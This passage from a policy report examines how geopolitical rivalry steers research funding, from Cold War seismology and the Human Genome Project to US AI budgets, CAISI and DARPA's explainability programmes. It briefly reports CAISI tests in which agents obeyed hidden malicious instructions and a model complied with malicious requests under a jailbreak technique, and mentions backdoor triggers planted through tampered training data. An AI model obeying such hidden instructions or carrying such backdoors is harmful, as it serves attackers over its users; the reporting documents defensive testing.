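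In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether they could police a ban on nuclear tests. Explosions in the air were fairly easy to detect, but underground ones were harder because their vibrations resemble those of an earthquake. The experts concluded that about 180 monitoring posts around the world could detect underground explosions down to about five kilotons, roughly a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so a bomb of a given size would look like a smaller earthquake. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so the monitors would have many more false alarms to sort through.

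Telling explosions from earthquakes was a scientific problem. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so in principle the first movement at every station should be away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so some stations record a push and others a pull. Detecting this difference in a weak signal takes sensitive instruments in many places. In 1959 a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended a large research programme to the US government. The Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, took it on as Project Vela Uniform.

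Funding for American seismology rose more than tenfold within a few years. Some of it paid for a network of about 120 stations in some 60 countries, with identical instruments and records open to any researcher. Seismologists had previously struggled to compare readings because instruments differed from one observatory to the next. By the late 1960s they were using the network's records to map earthquakes precisely along the edges of the moving plates that make up the Earth's surface, which helped establish the theory of plate tectonics.

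The programme did not lead to a full ban. The treaty of 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Rivalry also led to funding for research on how to hide tests, which helped opponents of a ban. The physicist Albert Latter calculated in 1959 that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a large underground cavity. In 1966 American scientists tried this in a Mississippi salt dome and found that the cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 70.

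The distinction between research that helps a state and research that constrains it fits Vela Uniform better than it may seem to. The programme encouraged caution between the superpowers, but it mainly served a government that wanted to know what its opponent was doing. It did nothing for Americans who lived downwind of the Nevada test site, whose government had less interest in measuring what the fallout had done to them. The lesson for AI is narrow but encouraging. If the United States and China wanted to limit some kind of AI system but did not trust each other, each would have a reason to pay for research on checking the other's compliance, and the methods could be useful to everyone.

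### What a race does to the quality of the work

These histories concern which topics scientists studied. The statistical evidence is better on how carefully scientists work when others are chasing the same result, though it comes from races between laboratories, not states. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the public Protein Data Bank. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit.

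The field suits the question because the archive records objective measures of each structure's quality, such as how sharply the data resolve the positions of atoms and how well the proposed shape fits those data. Hill and Stein used characteristics that predict later citations to estimate how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They measured competition by counting the teams that deposited structures of the same or a very similar protein at around the same time.

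The more promising proteins drew more competitors, and teams finished them faster but with worse results. Important proteins might simply be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein looked at scientists in large publicly funded consortia, who have less to gain from publishing first. The pattern was weaker among them, which suggests that racing, and not only difficulty, lowered quality. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

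The range is wide, but even its lower end is a large cost of haste in one field. The archive's checks revealed the damage, whereas an AI laboratory that rushes a safety evaluation leaves no comparable record. The study does not show that competition pushes researchers out of neglected topics. Its scientists were also competing for credit, so the results may not carry over to states. A state that fears defeat may accept more sloppiness than a biologist who fears losing a good publication, or it may impose checks because a faulty weapon could make it lose a war.

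### A protected share of the Human Genome Project

Governments can try to protect work that a race would drop by reserving money for it. The best-known example is the Human Genome Project, the international effort between 1990 and 2003 to read the complete sequence of human DNA. Some of its supporters in the US Congress had argued that Japan would otherwise take the lead in biotechnology. In 1988 James Watson, who led the NIH's part of the project, announced that some of its budget would go to studying the ethical, legal and social implications of the research. The NIH and the Department of Energy, which ran the American effort, each set aside between 3% and 5% of their genome money for this, and a 1993 law required the NIH to spend at least 5%.

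The law required the NIH to reserve at least 5% of its genome budget for work on ethics and law. That minimum would rise from $10 million to $20 million if the genome budget grew from $200 million to $400 million, so the main project could not crowd out the reserved work within that budget. The rule was tested in 1998, when the company Celera announced that it would sequence the genome faster than the public project. The public laboratories moved up their timetable, but the NIH could not pay for the extra speed by cutting ethics funding below the legal minimum.

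Supporters credit the programme with creating a community of scholars who understood both genetics and law before genetic tests were common. Some of them studied how insurers and employers might misuse test results, and in 2008 Congress barred health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information. It is hard to say how much the research contributed, since Congress took 13 years to pass such a law after members first proposed one in 1995.

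Critics of the programme accepted that its funding was secure but questioned what it achieved. In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives concluded that it had no proper route from research findings to policy. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the working group that advised the programme, resigned in 1996 in a dispute over the group's independence. Scholars who depended on the genome agencies for grants had little reason to ask whether parts of the project should go ahead. Others mocked the scheme as a job-creation programme for bioethicists. A reserved share of funding therefore protects papers and careers better than influence. A government that wanted accountability research on AI to change decisions would need to require somebody to respond to it.

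### How far the lessons apply to AI

The largest difference between AI research and Cold War science is who funds it. Defence agencies financed nearly all academic research in basic physics, and in the 1950s the Defense Department also provided a third of all research and development funding in American industry, according to Physics Today. Most of the money in AI is private, so a government could not redirect the field as OSRD did unless it changed what companies expected to earn, through contracts, subsidies or rules. Gross and Sampat are cautious about applying their results to today's larger and more global system of innovation.

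Reserving a share of public research money also achieves less when companies provide most of the funding. Suppose a country spends $100 million on AI research, with $90 million from companies and $10 million from the government. If the government sets aside 5% of its money for accountability and data protection, that is $500,000, or 0.5% of the total. To guarantee 5% of the total, it would have to set aside half of its own research money. It could instead require companies to contribute, but the Human Genome Project offers no precedent for that, since Celera had no such obligation.

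Myers's estimates may not apply to AI either. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment, new samples and years of retraining, whereas an AI researcher who moves from making models faster to testing them for bias can keep many of the same tools. Switching may therefore be easier in AI, which would let researchers respond faster when funding for a topic rises or falls. Recruiting newcomers, as the United States did after Sputnik, would still take time, because they have to be trained.

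Monitoring a rival's AI would be harder than detecting its nuclear tests. A seismic station in one country could record an explosion in another without permission, but no distant instrument can show what a model does inside a foreign data centre. Checking would require access that a rival may refuse, so distrust alone might not produce an AI counterpart of Vela Uniform, the US programme that funded seismology to detect underground nuclear tests.

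Public money could still matter a great deal to research on audits and limits on data, which companies have little commercial reason to study. Researchers who audit a company's products also need outside funding to stay independent. Even a small shift in a government's budget could therefore affect research on accountability and data protection more than capability research, whose main backers would hardly notice it.

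## Has the United States moved public money away from this work?

Since 2025 the US government has stopped asking for research on fairness and ethics in AI, but it still asks for research on interpretability and robustness. In fiscal 2025 Congress held NSF's main research account level, and the agency planned to spend 52% more on AI and 23% less on social science. The White House then proposed much deeper cuts for 2026, which Congress refused. NSF's budget tables have one line for AI and none for explainability, accountability or data protection, so evidence of funding changes in those areas has to come from individual programmes, cancelled grants and proposed closures.

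After Congress enacts a budget, an agency divides up the money in a current plan before it awards grants. The fiscal year begins on 1 October and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026.

### What the government asked researchers to study

The United States published its first national plan for AI research in 2016, under President Obama. One of its seven strategies addressed the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI, including fairness and accountability. Another, on safety and security, included making systems easier to explain.

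The first Trump administration updated the plan in 2019, a few months after the president signed an order on maintaining American leadership in AI. The update kept all seven strategies and added one on partnerships with business. The Biden administration kept all eight in 2023 and added one on international collaboration. The strategy on ethics therefore stayed in the plan for years after American leaders had begun to treat AI as a contest.

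The White House also sends federal agencies a yearly memo on which research to favour in their next budget requests. Axios (2023) reported that the August 2023 memo, for fiscal 2025, put "trustworthy" AI first. In it, the White House asked agencies to fund work that would reduce threats to "privacy, civil rights and civil liberties", among other things.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the second Trump administration wrote that developers often cannot explain why a model produced an output, and that this makes AI hard to use in defence and other fields where lives are at stake. It recommended more research on interpretability, control and robustness, including a programme led by the defence research agency DARPA. It also recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, remove references to misinformation, climate change,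 and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Companies use this voluntary guide to check their systems for possible harm.

The next research memo followed the same division. In *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, Russell Vought and Michael Kratsios (2025), who run the White House budget and science offices, asked for work on interpretability, controllability, resistance to attack, and better ways of measuring AI's reliability. They did not ask for work on fairness, and they described earlier federal research as "weighed down by woke ideology". They mentioned privacy in connection with wireless networks, not AI.

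The memo for fiscal 2028 has no request for interpretability research either. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026) concentrated on using AI to speed up other sciences. Its centrepiece was the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Kratsios and Vought wrote that the programme would avoid "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant".

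That reasoning might justify leaving interpretability to companies, several of which have teams working on it, but it does not justify leaving out audits for discrimination or limits on data collection. Kratsios and Vought wrote that government research is most useful where the benefits are spread widely and hard for a private company to capture. A test that protects loan applicants from a biased model fits that description well.

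A month later, the White House also included interpretability in a list of technologies critical to national security, published in its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). The other AI entries include control, adversarial robustness, and privacy-preserving machine learning. The list has no entry for fairness or ethics. The previous list, from February 2024, included technologies for the responsible use of AI and had a category with "data privacy" in its title. In the new list, the corresponding category is "information management and cybersecurity".

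| Document | Explainability or interpretability | Fairness and ethics | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| National plans, 2016, 2019 and 2023 | Yes | Yes, as a separate strategy | Yes |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | No | As a condition on building data sets |
| Memo for fiscal 2027, September 2025 | Yes | No | For wireless networks only |
| Memo for fiscal 2028, July 2026 | No | No | No |
| Security technology strategy, August 2026 | Yes | No | As a machine-learning technique |

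This is roughly what one would expect if governments in a race favour research that helps them compete and neglect research that constrains them. Methods for finding a model's faults and techniques for training on data without exposing it stayed on the agenda, while the protection of people against unfair decisions disappeared. But wording is easy to change, and the fiscal 2028 memo shows how quickly a topic can drop off one list and appear on another.

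NSF made a smaller change to its own wording. For fiscal 2026, NSF promised in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* to support research on the "explainability and robustness of AI-based decision-making". A year later, its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) replaced this with "interpretability, control and robustness", almost the phrase used in the Action Plan. The new wording puts more emphasis on a system's operators and less on the people its decisions affect. But researchers often use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and one changed phrase can't show that NSF chose different projects.

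### AI's growing share of a smaller request

NSF reports its AI spending as one total for all its departments. The table shows these totals next to the agency's discretionary budget, the part of its funding that Congress sets each year.

| Fiscal year | Stage | AI | Whole agency | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Current plan | $635.65m | $9,060m | 7.0% |
| 2025 | Current plan | $965.18m | $8,826m | 10.9% |
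| 2026 | Request | $655.23m | $3,903m | 16.8% |
| 2026 | Enacted | Not yet decided in April 2026 | $8,750m | Unknown |
| 2027 | Request | $655.23m | $3,963m | 16.5% |

Between the 2025 plan and the 2027 request, AI funding falls by $310 million, or 32%, while the agency's total budget falls by 55%. AI's share of the budget therefore rises from 10.9% to 16.5%. If the White House had cut AI at the same rate as the agency as a whole, the request for AI would have been about $433 million. It instead requested roughly $220 million more than that for AI and made deeper cuts to other subjects.

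The size of the fall depends heavily on the starting year. The 2027 figure is the same as the 2026 request, which was 3% higher than the plan for 2024. It looks like a deep cut only because AI spending rose by more than half in 2025. Some of that rise may come from labelling more grants as AI. NSF warns that its AI total may overlap with other topics, and officials have a reason to use the label more widely when a president makes AI a priority.

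The White House's budget request for fiscal 2026 would have cut AI far less than other research in NSF's computing directorate, its main department for computer science. According to NSF's *Summary Tables* for that year, the White House asked for $346 million for the directorate, 65% less than in 2024. AI would have received $285 million of this, or 82%, compared with 35% in 2024. All other computing research would have received about $62 million, down from $647 million.

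The same tables assign the directorate $77 million for wireless networks, quantum computing, manufacturing, microchips and biotechnology, which is more than the $62 million left after AI, so NSF must be counting some of the money twice. Research on the security of AI systems, for example, could still be funded as AI research, but very little money would have been left for privacy research unrelated to AI.

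The 2026 request would also have moved AI money between disciplines. It would have cut AI funding by 17% in computing but raised it from $20 million to $50 million in biology, and from under $2 million to $24 million in the geosciences. Kratsios and Vought later asked every agency to make the same shift from studying AI to using it. An explainability researcher in a computer science department could lose funding in a year when NSF's total AI funding rose.

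A few other cuts in the 2027 request fit poorly with the idea that the government is spending to win a technological race. Funding would fall by 37% for quantum information science, which the White House ranks with AI as a top priority. It would fall by 70% for materials and manufacturing, a category that includes semiconductors, and by the same share for a scholarship scheme that trains cybersecurity staff for the government. The White House was trying to shrink NSF as well as redirect it, and whether rivalry or domestic politics drove that is a separate question.

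### What Congress did with the requests

Congress has paid limited attention to what presidents ask for NSF.

| Fiscal year | President making the request | Requested | Provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Trump | $6.65bn | $7.77bn |
| 2020 | Trump | $7.07bn | $8.35bn |
| 2022 | Biden | $10.17bn | $8.86bn |
| 2024 | Biden | $11.35bn | $9.06bn |
| 2026 | Trump | $3.90bn | $8.75bn |

The requests in the table range from under $4 billion to over $11 billion, while the amounts provided stay between $7.8 billion and $9.1 billion. For 2026, even the bill from the Republican-led House committee included $7.0 billion, 79% more than the request, according to the Congressional Research Service. The final act gave NSF's research account $7,176.5 million, the same as in 2024 and 2025.

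Congress did agree to some cuts. It cut the science education account by 20% and the money for NSF's staff and offices by 21%, to the amount the White House had requested. Fewer staff now have to award about the same amount of research money.

Rivalry with China has not led Congress to provide the larger budgets that some of its members promised. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which many of its supporters in Congress presented as a response to China, authorised $17.8 billion for NSF in fiscal 2026. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress provided less than half of that amount.

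Congress's refusal to cut NSF kept most research funded but did little to determine which research. Congress sets totals for a handful of accounts and gives direction on some programmes, and NSF decides most of the rest. The best evidence that money moved therefore comes from fiscal 2025, when Congress kept NSF's research account flat and the agency divided it differently.

In that year's plan, NSF put $330 million more towards AI than in 2024. Funding for its social science directorate and the attached statistics centre fell from $290 million to $224 million. The computing directorate lost 6%, and no other research directorate changed by more than about 1%. NSF was allocating money that Congress had already provided, so these choices are better evidence than any budget request.

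The consequences would be far larger if Congress accepted a budget request like the one for 2027. Under that request, NSF estimates that it would make 2,900 competitive awards, down from 7,400 in 2025, and fund 8% of proposals instead of 19%. The number of graduate students on its grants would fall from about 40,200 to 13,000. Many researchers who study audits and privacy start out as graduate students on these grants, and companies have less reason to train people for that work than for building models.

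### Accountability research: an expired programme, cancelled grants and a closure

NSF's best-known programme on bias in AI ended before Trump returned to office. In 2019 the agency and Amazon agreed to provide up to $10 million each over three years for research on fairness in AI, with NSF choosing the projects. They announced their last round of awards in early 2022 and did not renew the programme. Rivalry between states is an unlikely explanation, since the Biden administration was then asking for more work on trustworthy AI. Counting the programme's end among the 2025 changes would exaggerate them.

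The grant cancellations of 2025 were a much sharper break. On 18 April that year, NSF announced that it was ending grants that did not match its priorities, including work on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. By the end of May it had cancelled more than 1,500. Science education lost the most. In June, a federal judge in California ordered NSF to restore grants to researchers at the University of California, so not all the cancellations were permanent.

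The number of these grants that concerned AI is uncertain, because NSF's list gave each grant's title and directorate but did not mark the ones on algorithmic bias. A project on why a hiring tool rejects more women could fall under the ban because of its subject, but one on why the same tool fails on badly scanned CVs would not. Senator Ted Cruz had already published a list of more than 3,400 NSF grants that he considered ideological, which gave applicants another reason to avoid words such as "equity". Some may have changed their wording without changing their research, in which case counting fairness grants by title would overstate the fall.

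Cancelling grants did not reduce NSF's total spending. The agency's accounts show that it spent $7.41 billion from its main research account in fiscal 2025, more than the $7.18 billion Congress had provided for the year, probably because NSF can add money left over from earlier years. Unspent money from the cancelled projects was therefore available for other research, so NSF could move public money from one kind of work to another without a vote on the budget.

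The proposed closure of the Directorate for Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences would do more lasting damage to accountability research. The directorate funds lawyers, sociologists, economists and psychologists, and one of its programmes is called Accountable Institutions and Behavior. Computer scientists can measure whether a risk score makes more mistakes about black defendants, but other kinds of researchers are usually needed to find out whether judges follow the score or whom a defendant can hold responsible.

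In its 2027 request, NSF said it would close the directorate, which had $150 million in the 2025 plan, excluding the statistics centre. Grants that match the administration's priorities would move elsewhere in the agency. NSF gave behavioural and cognitive science as examples, but not law or ethics.

The request for 2026 would have cut the directorate's total by two thirds but raised its AI spending from $12.4 million to $15 million, so social scientists who studied AI would have had better prospects than their colleagues. The following year, the White House proposed closing the directorate.

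### Data protection: a surviving programme with weak partners

NSF funds privacy research mainly through Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, a programme that also covers computer security. President Biden's last budget request, for fiscal 2025, included the programme among the computing directorate's major investments, according to *NSF FY2025 Request* (2024) from the Computing Research Association, which represents university departments.

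The programme has since continued under new rules and a slightly different name, set out in NSF's *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*. NSF expected to spend $60 million a year on about 75 awards, if funds were available. A research project can receive up to $1.2 million over four years. Applicants could aim for review dates in September 2025 and January 2026, so the programme outlasted the change of president.

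NSF's rules also kept language that the White House had dropped elsewhere, stating that misuse of computer systems can amplify inequalities and that the harm falls heavily on vulnerable groups. But they defined trust as confidence in security, privacy and resilience, "particularly in the face of malicious intent". A study of how hackers extract patients' records from a model fits that definition easily. Researchers studying a company that lawfully collects more data than it needs may have to work harder to show that their project belongs, because it involves no obvious attacker.

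| Fiscal year | Stage | What happened to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Request | One of the computing directorate's major investments |
| 2026 | Programme rules | $60m a year expected, for about 75 awards |
| 2026 | Request | No line in NSF's summary of priority topics |
| 2026 | Enacted | Congress kept NSF's research account level, with no published figure for the programme |
| 2027 | Request | No line in the summary and no chapter |

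The missing lines make the programme's budget difficult to trace, but they don't prove a cut. The larger concern is that the 2027 request would cut all four directorates behind the programme. Computing would fall by 63%, mathematics and physical sciences by 67%, and science education by 64%, while social science would close. If the programme's $60 million fell by the same percentage as computing, about $22 million would remain, enough for 28 awards of the same average size.

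Funding for methods that let organisations use sensitive data would be somewhat safer from cuts. NSF runs a separate programme, Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice, from its technology and partnerships directorate, which helps to turn research into products. The 2027 request would cut that directorate by 43%, less than any of the four directorates behind the cyberspace programme. The smaller cut could mean that the government values privacy techniques because they make more data usable, or simply that it prefers research with commercial uses.

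Outside research funding, the Trump administration has strengthened one kind of data protection. Its security strategy supports a programme, in force since 2025, to keep Americans' genetic, health, location and financial records away from foreign adversaries. The programme protects people from the Chinese government but does not limit what American companies may collect about them. If research funding follows the same priority, privacy research will focus more on preventing theft by foreigners and less on reducing how much data is collected.

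### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The best-documented change of direction took place at the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models and develop methods for evaluating them. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, less than 2% of what NSF planned to spend on AI that year.

The institute did much of its work through a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members a new research agreement. In the old version, NIST had encouraged them to help find and fix models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth. In the new one, NIST omitted AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it wanted from members. It instead asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" and, in one working group,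 to develop tests that would expand America's global position in AI.

The agreement is unusually direct evidence because it concerns instructions to researchers and both versions came from the same office. It doesn't show what the members did afterward. Many of them pay for their own research, and a university team already studying discrimination could continue without the consortium.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It continued to test models with the companies that make them but concentrated on threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to examine foreign AI systems for backdoors and signs of foreign influence, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

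CAISI published its first large comparison of Chinese and American models that September. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four from OpenAI and Anthropic. Three of its findings concerned safety:

- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. An agent here is a program that uses a model to carry out work for someone.
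- With a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Testing whether a model follows hidden instructions or lets users evade its safeguards is robustness research, and the tests work on models from any country. CAISI has used similar methods on American models. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported fixing weaknesses that CAISI and its British counterpart had found in their systems. Rivalry therefore gave CAISI a reason to continue the kind of work it was set up to do as the AI Safety Institute.

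The third finding came from an audit for bias, which is a form of accountability research. The audit examined whether Chinese models follow the party's line, as the Action Plan had called for. So the government still audits AI for bias, but it chose to look for political bias in a rival's products. Its comparison of the two countries' models did not test whether any of them treats people differently by race or sex.

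## Does military funding help or harm research on explainable AI?

Military funding has helped research on explainable AI, but mainly the kind that serves the people who operate a system. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, ran the best-known programme in the field from 2017 to 2021 and is now setting up another. Its goal in both has been explanations that help analysts and soldiers decide when to rely on AI. People harmed by an AI system need different explanations, which defence money rarely pays for.

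### Why DARPA wanted explanations

DARPA planned its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme in 2015, according to the programme's software site, XAITK, and launched it in May 2017. China published its national AI plan two months later, so an AI race with China is unlikely to have prompted the programme.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes practical problems the agency faced. In one example, an intelligence analyst uses software that picks out suspicious activity in huge collections of images and video. The software raises many false alarms, and the analyst has to decide which findings to report. In another, an operator who sends out a self-driving vehicle needs to know where it is likely to go wrong.

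DARPA assumed that accuracy and explainability pulled against each other. Neural networks were the most accurate systems and the hardest to explain, while decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, were the reverse. The agency wanted methods that kept most of the accuracy, and it backed three approaches:

- **Open up the neural network.** A team at Raytheon BBN matched individual units in a network to recognisable concepts. Its system could then explain that a picture showed a bicycle because it contained wheels and handlebars.
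- **Build a model that people can follow.** Such a model might use explicit rules or a map of causes and effects.
- **Treat the model as a sealed box.** Researchers vary what goes in, watch what comes out, and construct a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way.

Eleven teams from universities and companies built the explainable AI systems. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the work. Much of the research used stand-ins for military tasks, such as simulated drones, the video game StarCraft II and questions about photographs.

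### What the user studies found

DARPA judged an explanation by whether it helped people, which required experiments with users. The evaluation plan had four conditions:

- The AI explained every decision.
- The same AI gave no explanations.
- The same AI gave partial explanations, so that researchers could see which parts mattered.
- Users worked with a leading conventional system that could not explain itself.

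Researchers measured whether users liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do, did their task better, and trusted the system when they should have.

Trust in an AI is a poor goal on its own. Suppose an analyst has to answer yes or no in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 80. If she always follows it, she gets 80 right. If its explanations lead her to reject 12 of its 20 mistakes and 4 of its correct answers, she gets 88 right. But if the explanations are equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong, she still gets 80 right and feels more confident in her answers.

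By the end of the programme, about 12,700 people had taken part in its studies. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, slides for a talk in July 2021, listed the main findings:

- People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions alone.
- Explanations improved performance only when a task was hard enough for people to need the help.
- Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.
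- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make people do worse.

These findings support DARPA's original reasoning, since an analyst most needs help when the software is wrong. They also show that whether people like an explanation is weak evidence of whether it works. Turek reported the direction of the effects but not their size. About 85% of the participants did the experiments unsupervised, many of them online, so the results are little evidence of how explanations would affect soldiers under pressure. One of the development teams, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), concluded that researchers need to tailor explanations closely to the situations where people will use them.

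Some results were useful well beyond the armed forces. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained an AI's diagnoses of collapsed lungs from chest scans by showing radiologists similar cases. The radiologists became better at predicting the AI's answer than at diagnosing the condition themselves.

Other work cast doubt on the supposed trade-off between explainability and accuracy. A method from the University of California, Berkeley, checked whether an image classifier was basing its answer on the same kind of evidence as in training. Using this check to correct the classifier raised its accuracy in identifying types of aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%, and birds from 82.3% to 85.0%.

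### From explaining pictures to explaining agents

XAI produced its results before chatbots and AI agents came into wide use. Its researchers mostly explained single decisions, such as why a classifier labeled an image as a particular bird. But an agent may take hundreds of steps before anything visibly goes wrong, and the cause may be an early step.

Interpretability methods have also changed. Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, have broken the internal activity of language models into millions of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers can strengthen or suppress a feature and see how the model's answers change, which gives better evidence of cause than a heat map laid over a picture. The Raytheon BBN team did earlier, related work when it matched units to concepts, but AI companies have done much of the recent research.

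Defence agencies put more emphasis on robustness and assurance (evidence that a system will behave as its users expect). According to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, the agency invested more than $2 billion in AI from 2018 through its AI Next campaign, then turned to trustworthiness in a successor, AI Forward.

XAI contributed to security research. An attacker can tamper with training data so that a hidden trigger, such as a coloured patch, makes a classifier give the wrong answer. A team at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that helped people find such tampering, and in September 2020 a person using it did better than the automated detectors of the time.

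In February 2026 DARPA launched CLARA, a programme to combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). The logical part should produce proofs that people can check, a stricter kind of explanation than most XAI teams attempted.

### AI Forge, the programme in the Action Plan

In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told DARPA to develop interpretability, control and robustness with NSF and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. In January 2026 the resulting programme, AI Forge, brought together eight leading AI companies and AI chiefs from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies to agree on which problems mattered.

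In June 2026, DARPA published 15 research problems in *AI Forge* (2026). In one, researchers must trace a failure that emerged over many steps, and they must do so without looking inside the model. In another, they must automate explanations without producing fluent but false accounts. DARPA wrote that many existing methods show only that a feature mattered, and it asked for methods that identify causes and predict how a model will behave under stress.

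DARPA argued that industry neglects these problems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". If so, AI Forge adds research that companies would not have paid for. The argument is plausible for problems that arise in unusual military conditions. It is weaker for interpretability in general, since AI companies have their own reasons to find out why their models fail.

| Date | What happened |
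|---|---|
| July 2025 | The White House assigned the programme to DARPA |
| January 2026 | Companies and agencies met to choose the problems |
| June 2026 | DARPA published 15 research challenges |
| August 2026 | 129 institutions had joined, and no projects were active |
| By late October 2026 | An agenda for the second round added a fourth field, AI assurance |

The details for August come from *About AI Forge* and those for October from *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, both by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. It is too early to judge AI Forge by its results.

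The first round limited each project to $1.5 million and 12 months, with computing costs on top. The Defense Department put the programme at $40 million in an announcement published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. That would pay for about 26 projects at the first-round limit.

### What the Pentagon plans to spend

The Defense Department, which has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025, divides its early research into basic and applied. Basic research seeks general knowledge, and applied research works towards a particular need. The White House asked Congress to cut both for fiscal 2027. These figures come from the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026):

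| | 2025, actual | 2026, regular budget | 2026, with extra money from a 2025 law | 2027, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $2.68bn | $2.35bn | $2.40bn | $2.14bn |
| Applied research | $6.23bn | $7.16bn | $7.94bn | $6.09bn |

Compared with the regular 2026 budget, funding would fall by 9% for basic research and 15% for applied research. Basic research funding would fall by $129 million in the Army but rise by $14 million in the defence-wide account, which includes DARPA, according to the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request*.

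Congress may not agree with the White House. The White House requested $5.77 billion for applied research in the regular 2026 budget (Department of Defense, *FY 2026 President's Budget Exhibit R-1*, 2025), and Congress provided $1.39 billion more.

Even without cuts, basic and applied research are small parts of the department's spending. The department requested $343.7 billion for research, development, testing and evaluation in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. Together they would receive 2.4% of that, and most of the rest would go to developing and testing equipment.

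Military spending on AI has grown far faster than military research. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI research and development in 2024. *FY 2027 Department of War Budget*, an unofficial analysis, estimates that the 2027 request includes $58.5 billion for AI, of which $46 billion is labelled "sovereign AI infrastructure". The two figures cover different things, so comparing them directly would exaggerate the growth. But the $40 million for AI Forge is less than 0.1% of the 2027 figure. Explainability research could therefore receive more defence money than before and still be a tiny share of the Pentagon's AI spending.

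### Do military grants recruit universities?

Critics of this funding worry more about its effect on what academics choose to study than about its size. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined what the Defense Department asks of researchers. They started with 46,175 calls for proposals on the US government's grants website, narrowed these to the 9,292 from the Defense Department, and then kept only PDF files, which left 7,187 documents dating from late 2007 to late 2023.

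The researchers used software to search the documents, group successive editions of the same funding call and sort passages into 40 topics. They then read a selection closely, following three basic-research programmes over time and examining DARPA calls that mentioned AI.

Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic research" lets academics avoid asking how the military will use their work, while funding calls steer that work towards war. A 2024 call for a prestigious faculty fellowship invited "blue sky" research but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. In 2016, the neuroscience section of the fellowship's call included helping soldiers recover from brain injuries. Later calls focused on using brain research to inspire AI and on connecting soldiers to AI systems.

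"Basic Research, Lethal Effects" describes military funding of AI research as mutual enlistment, because academics influence the military too. New techniques appeared in military funding calls soon after they became popular in universities. In 2017 and 2018, officials complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and several calls forbade applicants to use it. Within a few years, officials were treating AI as inevitable while citing its flaws as reasons to fund more research.

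As early as 2010, DARPA asked for a surveillance camera that could justify its alerts by showing the relevant video. In a 2022 call, it described trust as a key to the Defense Department's adoption of autonomous systems. Research that makes a weapon understandable may therefore help the military field it sooner.

In a 2019 funding call, a DARPA office sought "increased lethality in an era of eroding dominance". Widder and colleagues connect such language to competition with China.

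Widder and colleagues rely on funding calls, which show what officials hoped to fund, but not what they eventually funded or what researchers did with the money. They present their reading of the calls as indicative, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. They also don't compare academics who took military money with similar academics who didn't, a comparison that historians of Cold War physics also lacked.

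The main argument for military funding is that it produces knowledge anyone can use. Bego (2026) notes in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* that semiconductors, GPS and the internet all grew out of Cold War defence contracts. AI Forge expects its projects to release their work under permissive open-source licences, so a hospital could use a method the programme paid for.

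One of the three schemes that Widder and colleagues followed recently awarded $7.5 million to a group of universities for AI that combines learning from data with logical rules, according to *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026). The researchers hope to make AI more reliable and transparent, and they will publish open-source software. They plan to test the AI on autonomous systems and emergency response, so both critics and supporters of military funding could fairly cite the project.

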